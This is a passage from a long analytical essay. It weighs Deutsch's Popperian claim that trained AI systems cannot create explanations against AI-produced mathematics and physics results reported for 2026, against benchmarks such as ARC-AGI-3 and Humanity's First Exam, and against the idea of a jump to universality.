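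Einstein's path to general relativity started from a thought experiment. In 1907 he realised that a man falling from a roof would not feel his own weight. Conversely, someone in a closed box accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall to the floor at the same rate, exactly as on Earth. He concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same. Zahavy says this step requires imagining bodily sensations and cannot come from manipulating words. He thinks a model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly have derived the rest of the theory. It might even have avoided a mistake that delayed Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann by about two years. In 1913 they came close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity.

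Zahavy's case against compression is convincing, but it concerns only one kind of error, errors in prediction. Einstein's theory of 1905 allowed no influence to travel faster than light, whereas in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance. Zahavy calls this conflict Einstein's motive, and he grants that a model searching the scientific literature for contradictions might have found one like it. A contradiction between two good theories shows that something is wrong, and Popper thought science starts from problems of this kind. A system trained on text and rewarded for resolving contradictions would therefore have had some guidance, although the reward would not have indicated which assumption to give up.

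The claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of abduction is also hard to reconcile with another of Zahavy's examples. He says that the ARC puzzles, in which a solver must work out a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, require an abductive leap because the examples are too few for statistics. OpenAI's o3 model had solved 87.5% of a set of these puzzles in December 2024, more than a year before he wrote. Zahavy replies that the puzzles test the leap without the physical simulation that inspired Einstein. That would mean the models lack simulation rather than abduction, and his evidence that simulation is necessary comes from one physicist's description of how he thought. He limits the proposal to the physical sciences and allows that mathematics may need something else.

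Zahavy differs most from Deutsch in what he recommends. He hopes to supply the missing ability with world models, networks that generate an environment and let a program act in it. The program could then cut the lift's cable and see what happens. These networks also learn from data. If he is right, language models lack something that physicists have, but a different kind of training may provide it.

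## New results in mathematics and science from trained systems

Open problems are a good test of the claim that trained systems only recombine what people gave them, because nobody has written down the answers. In the autumn of 2026, trained systems settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Whether these results refute the claim depends on what "recombine" means.

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) cites David Hilbert's definition of a formal proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements of the form "A" and "if A, then B". By this definition every proof, including Gauss's, is a recombination of axioms. The claim that machines only recombine therefore limits them only if it means that they can join ideas from the existing literature but cannot add one. The test for each result is whether it contains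 an object or a method that nobody had before.

### A new code for Unique Games

The clearest example is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each unknown is, for example, a digit from 0 to 9, and each clue gives the difference between two unknowns, such as "y is 3 more than x" (counting on from 9 to 0). If all the clues can be true at once, the puzzle is easy, because guessing one digit determines the others. If only 99% of them can, this method fails, because one false clue can make every digit deduced from it wrong. Khot conjectured that, with enough possible values for each unknown, it is NP-hard even to tell puzzles where nearly all the clues can be true at once from puzzles where hardly any can. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class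 of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

The conjecture matters because it implies that many standard approximation methods are the best possible. For example, one problem is to divide a network of people into two teams with as many friendships as possible between the teams. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and if Khot was right, guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

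Proofs of this kind usually write each value in a very redundant code, so that a few entries are enough to test it. The "long code" for three values lists all strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, and encodes the value 2 as the second digit of each, which gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. To test whether a table is such a codeword, one picks a random string, flips each of its digits with a probability of 10%, and compares the table's entries for the two strings. In a true codeword, the entries match 90% of the time, because they differ only if the digit it records has flipped. If the strings are long and the table instead records each string's majority digit, the entries match only about 80% of the time. This gap lets the test detect whether a table encodes a single value.

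Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards proving the conjecture for years, read OpenAI's paper on the night of its release. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her text messages about it in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by a strange recursive construction, and that it was different from both the long code and its more compact successor, the short code. People devised the general plan of encoding values and testing them with noise, but if Moshkovitz is right, they did not devise this code. Few people know the literature on this problem as well as she does.

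She was much less impressed with the writing. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She also found that it had irrelevant citations and appealed to earlier work without explaining how it got round known impossibility results, and she suspected that a more natural proof might exist. But the proof checker Lean accepts a version of the proof, so these complaints are about the exposition. *The Mathocalypse* said that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs of the other results.

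Two other results in the same release count against the narrow version of the claim. One is a method of multiplying $n\times n$ matrices in about $n^{9/4}$ steps, compared with the previous record of about $n^{2.37}$. Aaronson says that it takes a completely different approach from the methods that set earlier records. The other result answers a question about building quantum operations that he and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. Most people in the field expected the opposite answer, so a system that only repeated the majority expert opinion would have got it wrong.

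People were still making progress on Unique Games. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof. People might have proved the conjecture themselves before long. That would make the AI proof less remarkable, but it wouldn't mean that anyone had supplied the code.

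### Who had the idea for Navier–Stokes

It is much harder to say who had the new idea in the Navier–Stokes problem. The equations describe the velocity $u$ and pressure $p$ of a fluid such as water:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=-\nabla p+\nu\,\Delta u+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0$$

Here $\nu$ is the viscosity, or internal friction, and $f$ is any outside force. The question is whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. A simpler equation shows how this could happen. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, it equals $1/(1-t)$ at time $t$, which becomes infinite at $t=1$. Friction works against such growth, but for most of a century nobody could prove whether it always prevents infinite speeds in a real fluid.

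On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that speeds can become infinite under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's article *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

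OpenAI and Buckmaster disagree about whether OpenAI's agents found a method for one of the most famous problems in mathematics without help from Buckmaster's work or carried out somebody else's plan. Even that plan was partly a machine's, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked with one of Anthropic's models, as Ball (2026) notes in *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived*. On 20 November the two mathematicians released a proof that needs no outside force, again with heavy use of AI. Until someone can trace the history of the shared method and determine how much of it a person thought of, the case is weak evidence for or against the Popperian argument.

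### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Suppose each whole number $x$ had a chance of $1/\ln x$ of being prime, independently of the others. The expected number of primes up to a million would then be about 78,627. The actual number is 78,498, so the estimate is off by about 130. The hypothesis implies that the error up to any $n$ never grows much faster than $\sqrt n$, which is 1,000 when $n$ is a million. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, an infinite sum that encodes the primes. He conjectured that all its zeros, apart from some that are easy to find, lie on a single line in the complex plane.

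Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, the day he and Buckmaster released their work on fluids. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for the Dirichlet $L$-functions, an infinite family of relatives of the zeta function. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes*, 2026). There was no conventional paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes a four-page note that accompanied 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

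*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code, divides the argument into three stages.

1. Tools from the arithmetic side of number theory show that certain sums over primes stay below about $x^{1/2}$ throughout arbitrarily late stretches of the number line, each running from some $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$.
2. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would conflict with those bounds. There are therefore no zeros to the right.
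3. A known symmetry pairs any zero on the left with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

People had long understood the second and third stages in outline, and the hard part is the bound in the first. It uses ingredients familiar to any specialist, such as theta lifts, Galois representations and Iwasawa theory. The view that trained systems recombine therefore has a better case here than with Unique Games. The contents of the 17 million lines strengthen that case. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of them and that the rest builds tools. Many of these tools are mature theories that mathematicians had developed but nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

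Even so, number theorists had had those theories for decades, and none had obtained the bound. Andrew Wiles also proved Fermat's Last Theorem by combining large theories that other people had developed, and nobody thinks this shows he could not have new ideas. It is not settled whether a person also obtained the bound. According to Zhou's *The AI Era of Mathematics* (2026), Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, presented a 940-page work hours after Alpöge's announcement. A commenter on Aaronson's post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) asked whether a human had done it several months earlier.

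### When a proof is also an explanation

*AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to turn the Lean code into ordinary mathematical prose and got more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Twelve days later Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles another old question, the invariant subspace problem. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes the paper in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

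That problem concerns operators, which are linear rules for turning one vector into another. In a space with finitely many dimensions and complex coordinates, every operator maps some line through the origin into itself. With infinitely many dimensions, this can fail. For example, the operator that shifts a sequence one place to the right and puts a zero in front maps no line into itself, but it does map a smaller space into itself, the space of all sequences that begin with zero. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, the kind of infinite-dimensional space that physicists use in quantum theory, maps some smaller space into itself. Claude's paper constructs an operator that maps no such space into itself. Per Enflo had constructed an operator of this kind on a different type of infinite-dimensional space, in a proof of about a hundred pages published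 in 1987.

| Text | Length |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, original Lean code | 17.4 million lines |
| Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge's version in prose | more than 250,000 pages |
| Riemann hypothesis, rewritten Lean code for readers | 300,000 lines |
| Riemann hypothesis, shortest Lean code | 76,000 lines |
| Invariant subspace counterexample | 5 pages |

A short proof may explain very little, so the five pages do not necessarily explain more than the 17 million lines. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin refuted a conjecture of Euler's with a single equation that a computer had found, $27^5+84^5+110^5+133^5=144^5$. Anyone can check the equation, but it does not show why these numbers work.

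Reach, as Deutsch calls it, seems a better sign of explanation than length. For example, the product of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 6. One way to prove this is to check the six products from $0\times1\times2$ to $5\times6\times7$, since every other case behaves like one of these. Another is to note that among three consecutive numbers at least one is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3. Both proofs are valid, but the second has reach, because someone who knows it can see at once that the product of four consecutive numbers is a multiple of 24. Someone who knows only the first has to start checking again.

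By this standard, the Riemann proof looks better than its size suggests. One argument handles the zeta function and infinitely many related functions. Much of the length also proved unnecessary. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a 76,000-line version. Jay estimates that this would come to fewer than 1,300 pages at the ratio of lines to pages in Alpöge's prose version. Rubinstein (2026) records his checks of both versions on his page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He has also drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several models. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language, but so far proves none of them outright.

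But nobody can give the explanation yet. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist quoted by McBurnett, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians want proofs they can grasp and share, because a reader who follows a proof no longer has to trust anyone. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will take years.

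This complaint predates the results. William Thurston argued in 1994 that a computer proof of the four-colour theorem had left many mathematicians unhappy because what they seek is understanding. Terence Tao said in a public lecture in the summer of 2026, before OpenAI's announcements, that the field should care less about who proves a result first and more about finding the right proof. Deutsch had gone further in *The Fabric of Reality*, holding that the aim of mathematics is explanation, not certainty or even truth.

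A critical rationalist still cannot dismiss the Riemann proof just because no human understands it. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), Popper argued that knowledge can exist without a knower, giving the example of a computer-printed book of logarithms that nobody would ever read. If the proof's 76,000 lines contain a good explanation, they contain it whether or not anyone has read them. An earlier result gives some reason to think they do contain one. In October OpenAI announced an AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which limits the error in counting primes to roughly $n^{7/8}$. Nobody had previously proved a limit of this form with any fixed power below 1, and Ball quotes the number theorist James Maynard calling it the most important result in analytic number theory for a century. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that human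 experts have unpacked this proof, so at least one of these AI proofs contained ideas that people could extract.

### Where the systems fell back on old ideas

Other results from the same months fit the recombination view very well. One concerns elliptic curves, which have equations such as $y^2=x^3-2$. The tangent to this curve at the point (3, 5) meets the curve again at $x=1.29$, which gives another solution in fractions, and repeating such steps produces all the others. The curve has rank 1 because one starting point is enough. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. The curves they found are new, but the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006, as the Quanta Magazine article *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) explains.

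*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, gives reason to doubt that trained systems can already do research as people do. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

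Most of these failures are failures of criticism. A researcher who keeps a first attempt has made a conjecture but not looked hard enough for its errors, and one who prefers her own worse answer has misjudged which answer is better. In mathematics, Lean rejects an invalid step regardless of how the model judges it, but Epoch's tasks had no such check. The record of mathematical results also suggests that this check matters. By Aaronson's count, several AI results without a Lean certificate had needed to be withdrawn, but none with one had.

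The study is good evidence that a model able to prove hard theorems can still lack good judgement in open-ended research, as a Popperian would have predicted. It does not show that models cannot criticise their own work, since it covers only one organisation's tasks, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level at one of them, analysing a data centre.

### New theories in physics

Deutsch's examples of explanation mostly come from empirical science, so a new physical theory would test the argument more directly than a theorem would. The closest case in physics is a proposed theory of quantum gravity, a problem people have also suggested as a test of AGI. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works at OpenAI, posted an 83-page paper on the theory in November 2026. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026),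 Chandrasekaran worked with GPT-6 Astra over about 400 million tokens.

Physicists usually calculate the quantum effects of gravity as a series in powers of Newton's constant, $G$, and terms in the series come out infinite. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, starts instead from the surfaces that light rays trace out in spacetime. On these surfaces, Chandrasekaran solves the conditions that Einstein's theory places on the gravitational field. The remaining quantities become quantum operators, and the last step is to join neighbouring regions by summing over the states on their shared boundary. For one process, the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, this gives a finite answer where the series would give an infinite one. A simple integral behaves in the same way:

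$$\int_1^\infty\frac{dk}{k(1+Gk)}=\ln\frac{1+G}{G}$$

For $G=0.01$ the result is about 4.6. But if one expands the fraction in powers of $G$ before integrating, the first term is the integral of $1/k$, which is infinite.

If the theory were right, it would be an explanation in Deutsch's sense, an account of what spacetime is made of and how it behaves. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim thinks it is nowhere near established. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (Oppenheim, 2026), he points out that the theory belongs to a research programme whose original version stalled in the 1980s, and that the paper imposes the central symmetry of general relativity as an axiom when it needed to show that the theory has it. The argument for a finite number of states in a region is circular. Oppenheim also had a group of Claude models list the known obstacles to such theories and check the paper against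 each. They found that, of 21 obstacles, the paper solves one minor one, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and does not mention the other seven. He had not checked every detail of the models' work, but he knows the obstacles well enough to be confident in the overall verdict.

So this is not yet a case of a trained system producing a good new explanation of the physical world. Even if the theory succeeded, it would be a doubtful case, because a human expert wrote it within an established research programme. The paper tests its results mainly against earlier calculations, such as the known formula for black hole entropy.

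VentureBeat describes a more modest result of the same month. Physicists would like to define the Standard Model, their theory of particles and forces, on a grid of points in space and time. This is difficult because the weak nuclear force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, which is hard to reproduce on a grid. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist visiting OpenAI, supplied a strategy, and GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof. Craig calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". It makes an existing theory more precise rather than introducing a new one.

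### Replies open to a defender

A defender of the Popperian argument can say that people chose the problems. In October, after the first wave of results, the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) wrote in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* that humans gave the systems both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. After the Riemann proof, a researcher told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI lacks genuine creativity because no AI has ever come up with a question comparable to the Riemann hypothesis. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) calls this moving the goalposts.

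That is fair to anyone who used to say that machines could not solve such problems, but less fair to Deutsch, who years earlier had made choosing one's own aims part of what he means by AGI. Still, the fact that people chose the problems does not show that the systems had no new ideas. Hardly any mathematician has posed a question as important as Riemann's. Other people spent two decades on the Unique Games problem, which Khot posed, and nobody thinks that working on his question kept them from having ideas of their own.

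A more promising reply is that a proof checker supplied the criticism. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean relies on a small program, its kernel, to check every step, and that users are advised to run other checkers in case the kernel has a bug. The models therefore had a checker that people built, and the Epoch study suggests how much they need one. People also have to decide whether the statement in Lean matches what mathematicians meant, though even this is changing. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic admitted that only AI readers had judged the match for its proof that the algebraic complexity classes VP and VNP differ.

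Deutsch argued in "Creative Blocks", long before these results, that the difficulty lies in generating good hypotheses rather than in testing them. A kernel doesn't remove that difficulty, because it can reject a bad step but can't produce a new kind of code. The models had to find the steps themselves, so at least in mathematics, they did the part that Deutsch thought was hard.

The remaining reply is that mathematics is a special case. Frank says that mathematics, like chess, is a closed world with formal rules where machines were always going to do well. He says the rest of science depends on experiments whose results nobody can foresee, and on knowing from experience that things like planets and societies exist. Zahavy had already made an exception for mathematics in his argument.

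The comparison with chess understates what happened. The rules of chess fix every possible move in advance, while a mathematician can define new objects, as the Unique Games proof does. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the mathematician Kit Yates instead likens the Riemann proof to AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which human experts first took for a mistake. The chess comparison is also an awkward reply for Deutsch in particular, because he wrote in 1997 that mathematics aims at explanation. If it does, then a system that creates new mathematics with reach has created explanations, even if it has never seen a planet. Chandrasekaran's paper does nothing to refute Frank's point about experiments, which does not depend on that view of mathematics.

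## General intelligence as all or nothing

The fourth premise is that the ability to explain is all or nothing, so anything that can create some explanations can create all of them. A defender of the argument who admits that a trained system has created even one explanation in mathematics must therefore admit that it can create all the others. The premise also lets Deutsch say that current systems are not even steps towards AGI.

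### Jumps to universality

Deutsch supports the premise with a pattern from the history of technology that he calls the jump to universality. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he defines it as the tendency of gradually improving systems to suddenly gain much more ability, becoming universal in some domain.

Number systems are one of his examples. The largest Roman numeral is M, for 1,000, so writing a million takes either a thousand Ms or a new symbol, and larger numbers would soon require another. The decimal system removed this limit with a small change in the rules. The value of a digit depends on its place, so ten symbols are enough to write every whole number.

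Computers made a similar jump. Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine in the 1820s to produce mathematical tables by repeated addition, and it could do little else. His later Analytical Engine, which he never finished, could choose its next operation based on the results so far. With enough memory, it could have computed anything a modern computer can.

Logic gates show on a small scale why such jumps happen. Suppose a circuit has three inputs, each 0 or 1. These have eight combinations, so there are $2^8=256$ possible rules for turning them into an output. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. With only these two kinds of gate, an engineer can build circuits for 18 of the 256 rules, because changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change the output from 1 to 0, and the output cannot be the same for all eight combinations.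 If she also has NOT gates, which turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, she can build all 256.

The jump from 18 to 256 is real, but the AND and OR gates were steps towards it. An engineer who had only those two could do 7% of what was possible and needed only one more part to do the rest. Deutsch's definition allows for this, since it concerns systems that were already improving gradually. What a system can do may therefore increase suddenly even when progress on its parts is slow.

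Universality is also relative to a domain. Finite strings of decimal digits can express every whole number but not pi. By analogy, something could be a universal explainer in mathematics and useless at history.

### From some explanations to all

*The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* argues unusually explicitly that partial explainers do not exist. It starts from the claim that universal systems are easier to build than restricted ones. Washing machines, for example, contain general-purpose chips because programming one is easier than designing a chip that can only run a washing machine. In the same way, guessing and criticising apply to any problem, and restricting them to a few subjects would take extra work. The paper concludes that anything that can create some knowledge can create any knowledge. On this view, dogs and AlphaGo create none, and AlphaGo would already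 be universal if it could learn to ride a bicycle or post on LessWrong.

The washing machine is a poor example for this purpose. Manufacturers used mechanical timers for decades and switched to general-purpose chips after others had invented them and made them cheap. This suggests that limited devices become rare once a universal one exists, but they can still come first, as they did in computing.

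An explainer can also be limited without any extra work to restrict it, because one of its necessary parts may be weak. It may guess well only where it has suitable concepts, or notice its errors only where something checks its answers. The models in Epoch AI's study seem to be limited in the second way, since they prove theorems when Lean checks each step but judge their own research badly.

Some of Deutsch's readers try to derive the premise from the universality of computation. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* says that people's ability to solve any problem "falls out of" the Church–Turing thesis, according to which one simple type of machine can carry out every computation. But the critical rationalist post says that dogs' brains and washing-machine chips are also universal computers and create no knowledge. To be universal, a computer only has to be able to run any program it is given,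 which doesn't require it to come up with explanations.

Mathematicians can list a small set of operations, such as the three gates, and prove that it is sufficient for computation. Nobody has written such a list for explaining. Without one, nobody can prove that people have the complete set, or that a dog or a language model has none of it.

The comments on the post include a possible counterexample. One commenter claimed that anything able to generate hypotheses and test them by experiment could in theory also control a robot pianist or run a nail salon. Another pointed out that Adam, a successor to the 2004 Robot Scientist, will never do either. Adam generated hypotheses about yeast, designed experiments that could refute as many of them as possible, and ran the experiments in an automated laboratory. It rediscovered several known facts about cell biology, and later versions made new discoveries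 about particular genes. Defenders can say that Adam's designers supplied the important knowledge, but this repeats the argument about credit and doesn't show that partial explainers are impossible. One defender also offered to reword the claim so that everything except a universal knowledge creator has "zero, or approximately zero" potential to create knowledge, but "approximately zero" allows for degrees.

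In *David Deutsch*, an interview released in January 2022, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch about a cat that opens a door by climbing onto a counter and jumping on the handle, although it has never seen another cat do this. Patel thought the cat had made a conjecture and tested it. Deutsch answered that a wolf running through a forest also has to avoid trees it has never seen, and that its genes contain a very sophisticated program for turning new input into suitable behaviour. He said this takes no creativity, because the same program would make another wolf do the same thing in the same circumstances.

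That criterion would exclude people too. Deutsch thinks a person is also a program, and two copies of a program with the same memories and input will behave the same way unless chance affects them. He may have meant that all wolves behave alike regardless of their experiences. Biologists can test that claim, and the orcas that teach their young to hunt on beaches seem to be evidence against it.

Patel also asked whether a system like AlphaZero, which started from an almost blank network, could work out the right trades if it were trained on financial history. Deutsch said this was possible in chess but not in the economy, where most value comes from new ideas such as the smartphone. So he allows that a system can find things out in one domain and not in another. To keep the all-or-nothing premise, he has to say that finding good chess moves is a different kind of achievement from explaining.

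### Differences between people

If every human is a universal explainer, everyone should be able to come up with the theory of quantum computing, as Deutsch did. Patel doubted that everyone could, citing an American survey in which 21–24% of adults were at the lowest level of literacy and could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip.

Deutsch replied that a defect in the brain could explain this in a few people but not in a quarter of the population. He attributed the difference in the rest to their ideas and interests, which he compared to software. Brett Hall, for example, would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives, forced to migrate, quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. In his view, people who cannot read a driving licence in effect live in a different culture. To understand quantum computing, they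 might have to learn to read and to think in terms of logic where they now think in terms of pride or fear.

Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families. He said that their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that adoptive parents might be unknowingly responding to some trait the twins share. This is a bad explanation by his own standard, because he specified neither the trait nor the parents' response and could replace either with something else. But he offered it only to show that the twin data do not prove that brains differ in their capacity, and he is right about that. Genes might also affect people's interests.

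Even if Patel is right about the twins, his evidence does not refute universality. An old laptop can run the same programs as a supercomputer if it has enough time and memory. Similarly, someone might be able to explain anything in principle but need 500 years to work out quantum computing. However, Patel's evidence does cast doubt on the premise's practical importance. If universal explainers can differ this much, knowing that something is one is little help in predicting what it will achieve.

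In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong thread, contributors argue that finite memory limits which ideas a person can have at all, as well as how quickly. Deutsch answers that people can add memory, and quotes Einstein's remark that "My pencil and I are more clever than I." One contributor objects that the understanding then belongs to the person and the pencil together. Another says that, with an endless notebook and unlimited time, they could compute an astronomically large number by following rules and still not understand the result. The Riemann proof is a real example. A patient person could in principle check all 76,000 lines by hand, but doing so would not explain why the theorem is true.

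Deutsch's defence of human universality also makes it harder for his followers to deny universality to machines. Deutsch looks for a missing interest or missing background knowledge when a person cannot do something, but according to the critical rationalist post, AlphaGo has no creativity at all because it cannot ride a bicycle. Deutsch's approach is reasonable for people, since the children of illiterate parents regularly become engineers and physicists. But then the test for a machine should also be whether further learning makes up for what it lacks.

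### One model, many tasks

In the thread under that post, from around the release of AlphaZero in 2017, defenders named results that would impress them. One said creating knowledge in several very different fields would be enough to make a system universal. Another listed fields AlphaZero could not enter, including architecture, chemistry, website design, poetry and knitting.

Single models now work in most of these. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model achieved leading results in software engineering, science and office work, and scored 98% on the hardest level of a test of research mathematics. The model also builds websites, designs circuit boards and fills in tax forms. Defenders can again credit the people who wrote the training text, though this explanation is less convincing for a new proof or an unfamiliar game.

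In the same thread, a defender had pointed out that AlphaGo's successor could not even learn the rules of its own game, whereas people can learn the rules of any game. He said that a system able to do this "would be remarkable".

### Games without instructions

A test that requires nearly this appeared in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on it, describes a collection of new video games, each shown as a 64×64 grid of coloured cells. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, or can click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. To win, a player has to guess the rules, act on the guess and revise it when something unexpected happens, which is conjecture and criticism on a small scale.

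The foundation paid members of the public to try the games. It kept a game only if at least two of ten people completed every level at their first encounter, so its statement that humans can solve all the games means that *some* people can solve each one. The score depends on the number of actions. If a typical successful person needs $h$ actions for a level and the model needs $a$, the model scores

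$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, with a small bonus for using fewer actions than the person. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best of four leading models | 0.5% | not tested |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and both November scores come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

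In the standard setup, only the notes the model saves carry over from one request to the next. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed all six levels of one game with these two settings on. No leading model had got past the first level of that game in the official setup. A person who forgot every unwritten thought between moves would also play badly, so the adapted score is the better measure of what the model can work out. The standard score shows how much the model still depends on the software around it.

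The rise from under 1% to 100% in eight months looks like a jump to universality partly because the scoring exaggerates how sudden it was. The foundation stops a run once the model has used five times as many actions as a typical person, so a model that needs six times as many gets nothing for the level. A model that needs five times as many gets 4%, one that needs twice as many gets 25%, and one that needs the same number gets 100%. A model that steadily wasted fewer moves would therefore seem to improve suddenly. The two settings also made the rise look more sudden, since they multiplied the score without changing the model's weights.

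If trained systems cannot guess and criticise, their scores on unfamiliar games should have stayed near zero, or risen only as people built in knowledge of those games. Instead, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that it wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it had invented, and used them to plan. These rules describe what is in the game and how it behaves, which is close to what Deutsch means by an explanation, even if the game's world is tiny.

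The most serious doubt is whether the games were unfamiliar. *ARC-AGI-3* warned that developers could train models on huge numbers of their own imitations of the games. It also gave evidence that models knew the foundation's earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 had used the tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although it wasn't in the prompt. Such practice would make GPT-6 Astra's score less impressive. But the foundation designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones, and even a well-practised player has to discover the rules of a new game. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, called the result impressive but no proof of AGI. He said the key question is how robust the ability is, and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

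The rise also surprised people whose views don't depend on Popper's. The paper had argued in the spring that models reason well only in subjects that their training covers and whose answers can be checked exactly, and that this suggested they were still far from AGI.

### Easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looks for the opposite kind of evidence, failures on questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers built each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the error rates are higher than they would be for easy questions in general.

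The five best of 18 models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants. Small error rates add up, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time if its errors are independent. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score on the strict measure, 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The same model mastered every hidden ARC game, but it still sometimes makes simple mistakes such as miscounting mugs.

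Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped the models much less with visual perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also shows consistent weaknesses in current models.

The five best models scored 100% when a single success was enough, so they had the ability and used it unreliably. Their errors therefore don't prove that they understand nothing, though a Popperian could read them that way. Universality concerns what a system *can* do, and Deutsch would not deny it to a person who makes careless mistakes or has poor eyesight. The exam is a bigger problem for the view that all minds fall on a single scale from worm to Einstein, on which a model capable of research mathematics should easily answer questions about mugs.

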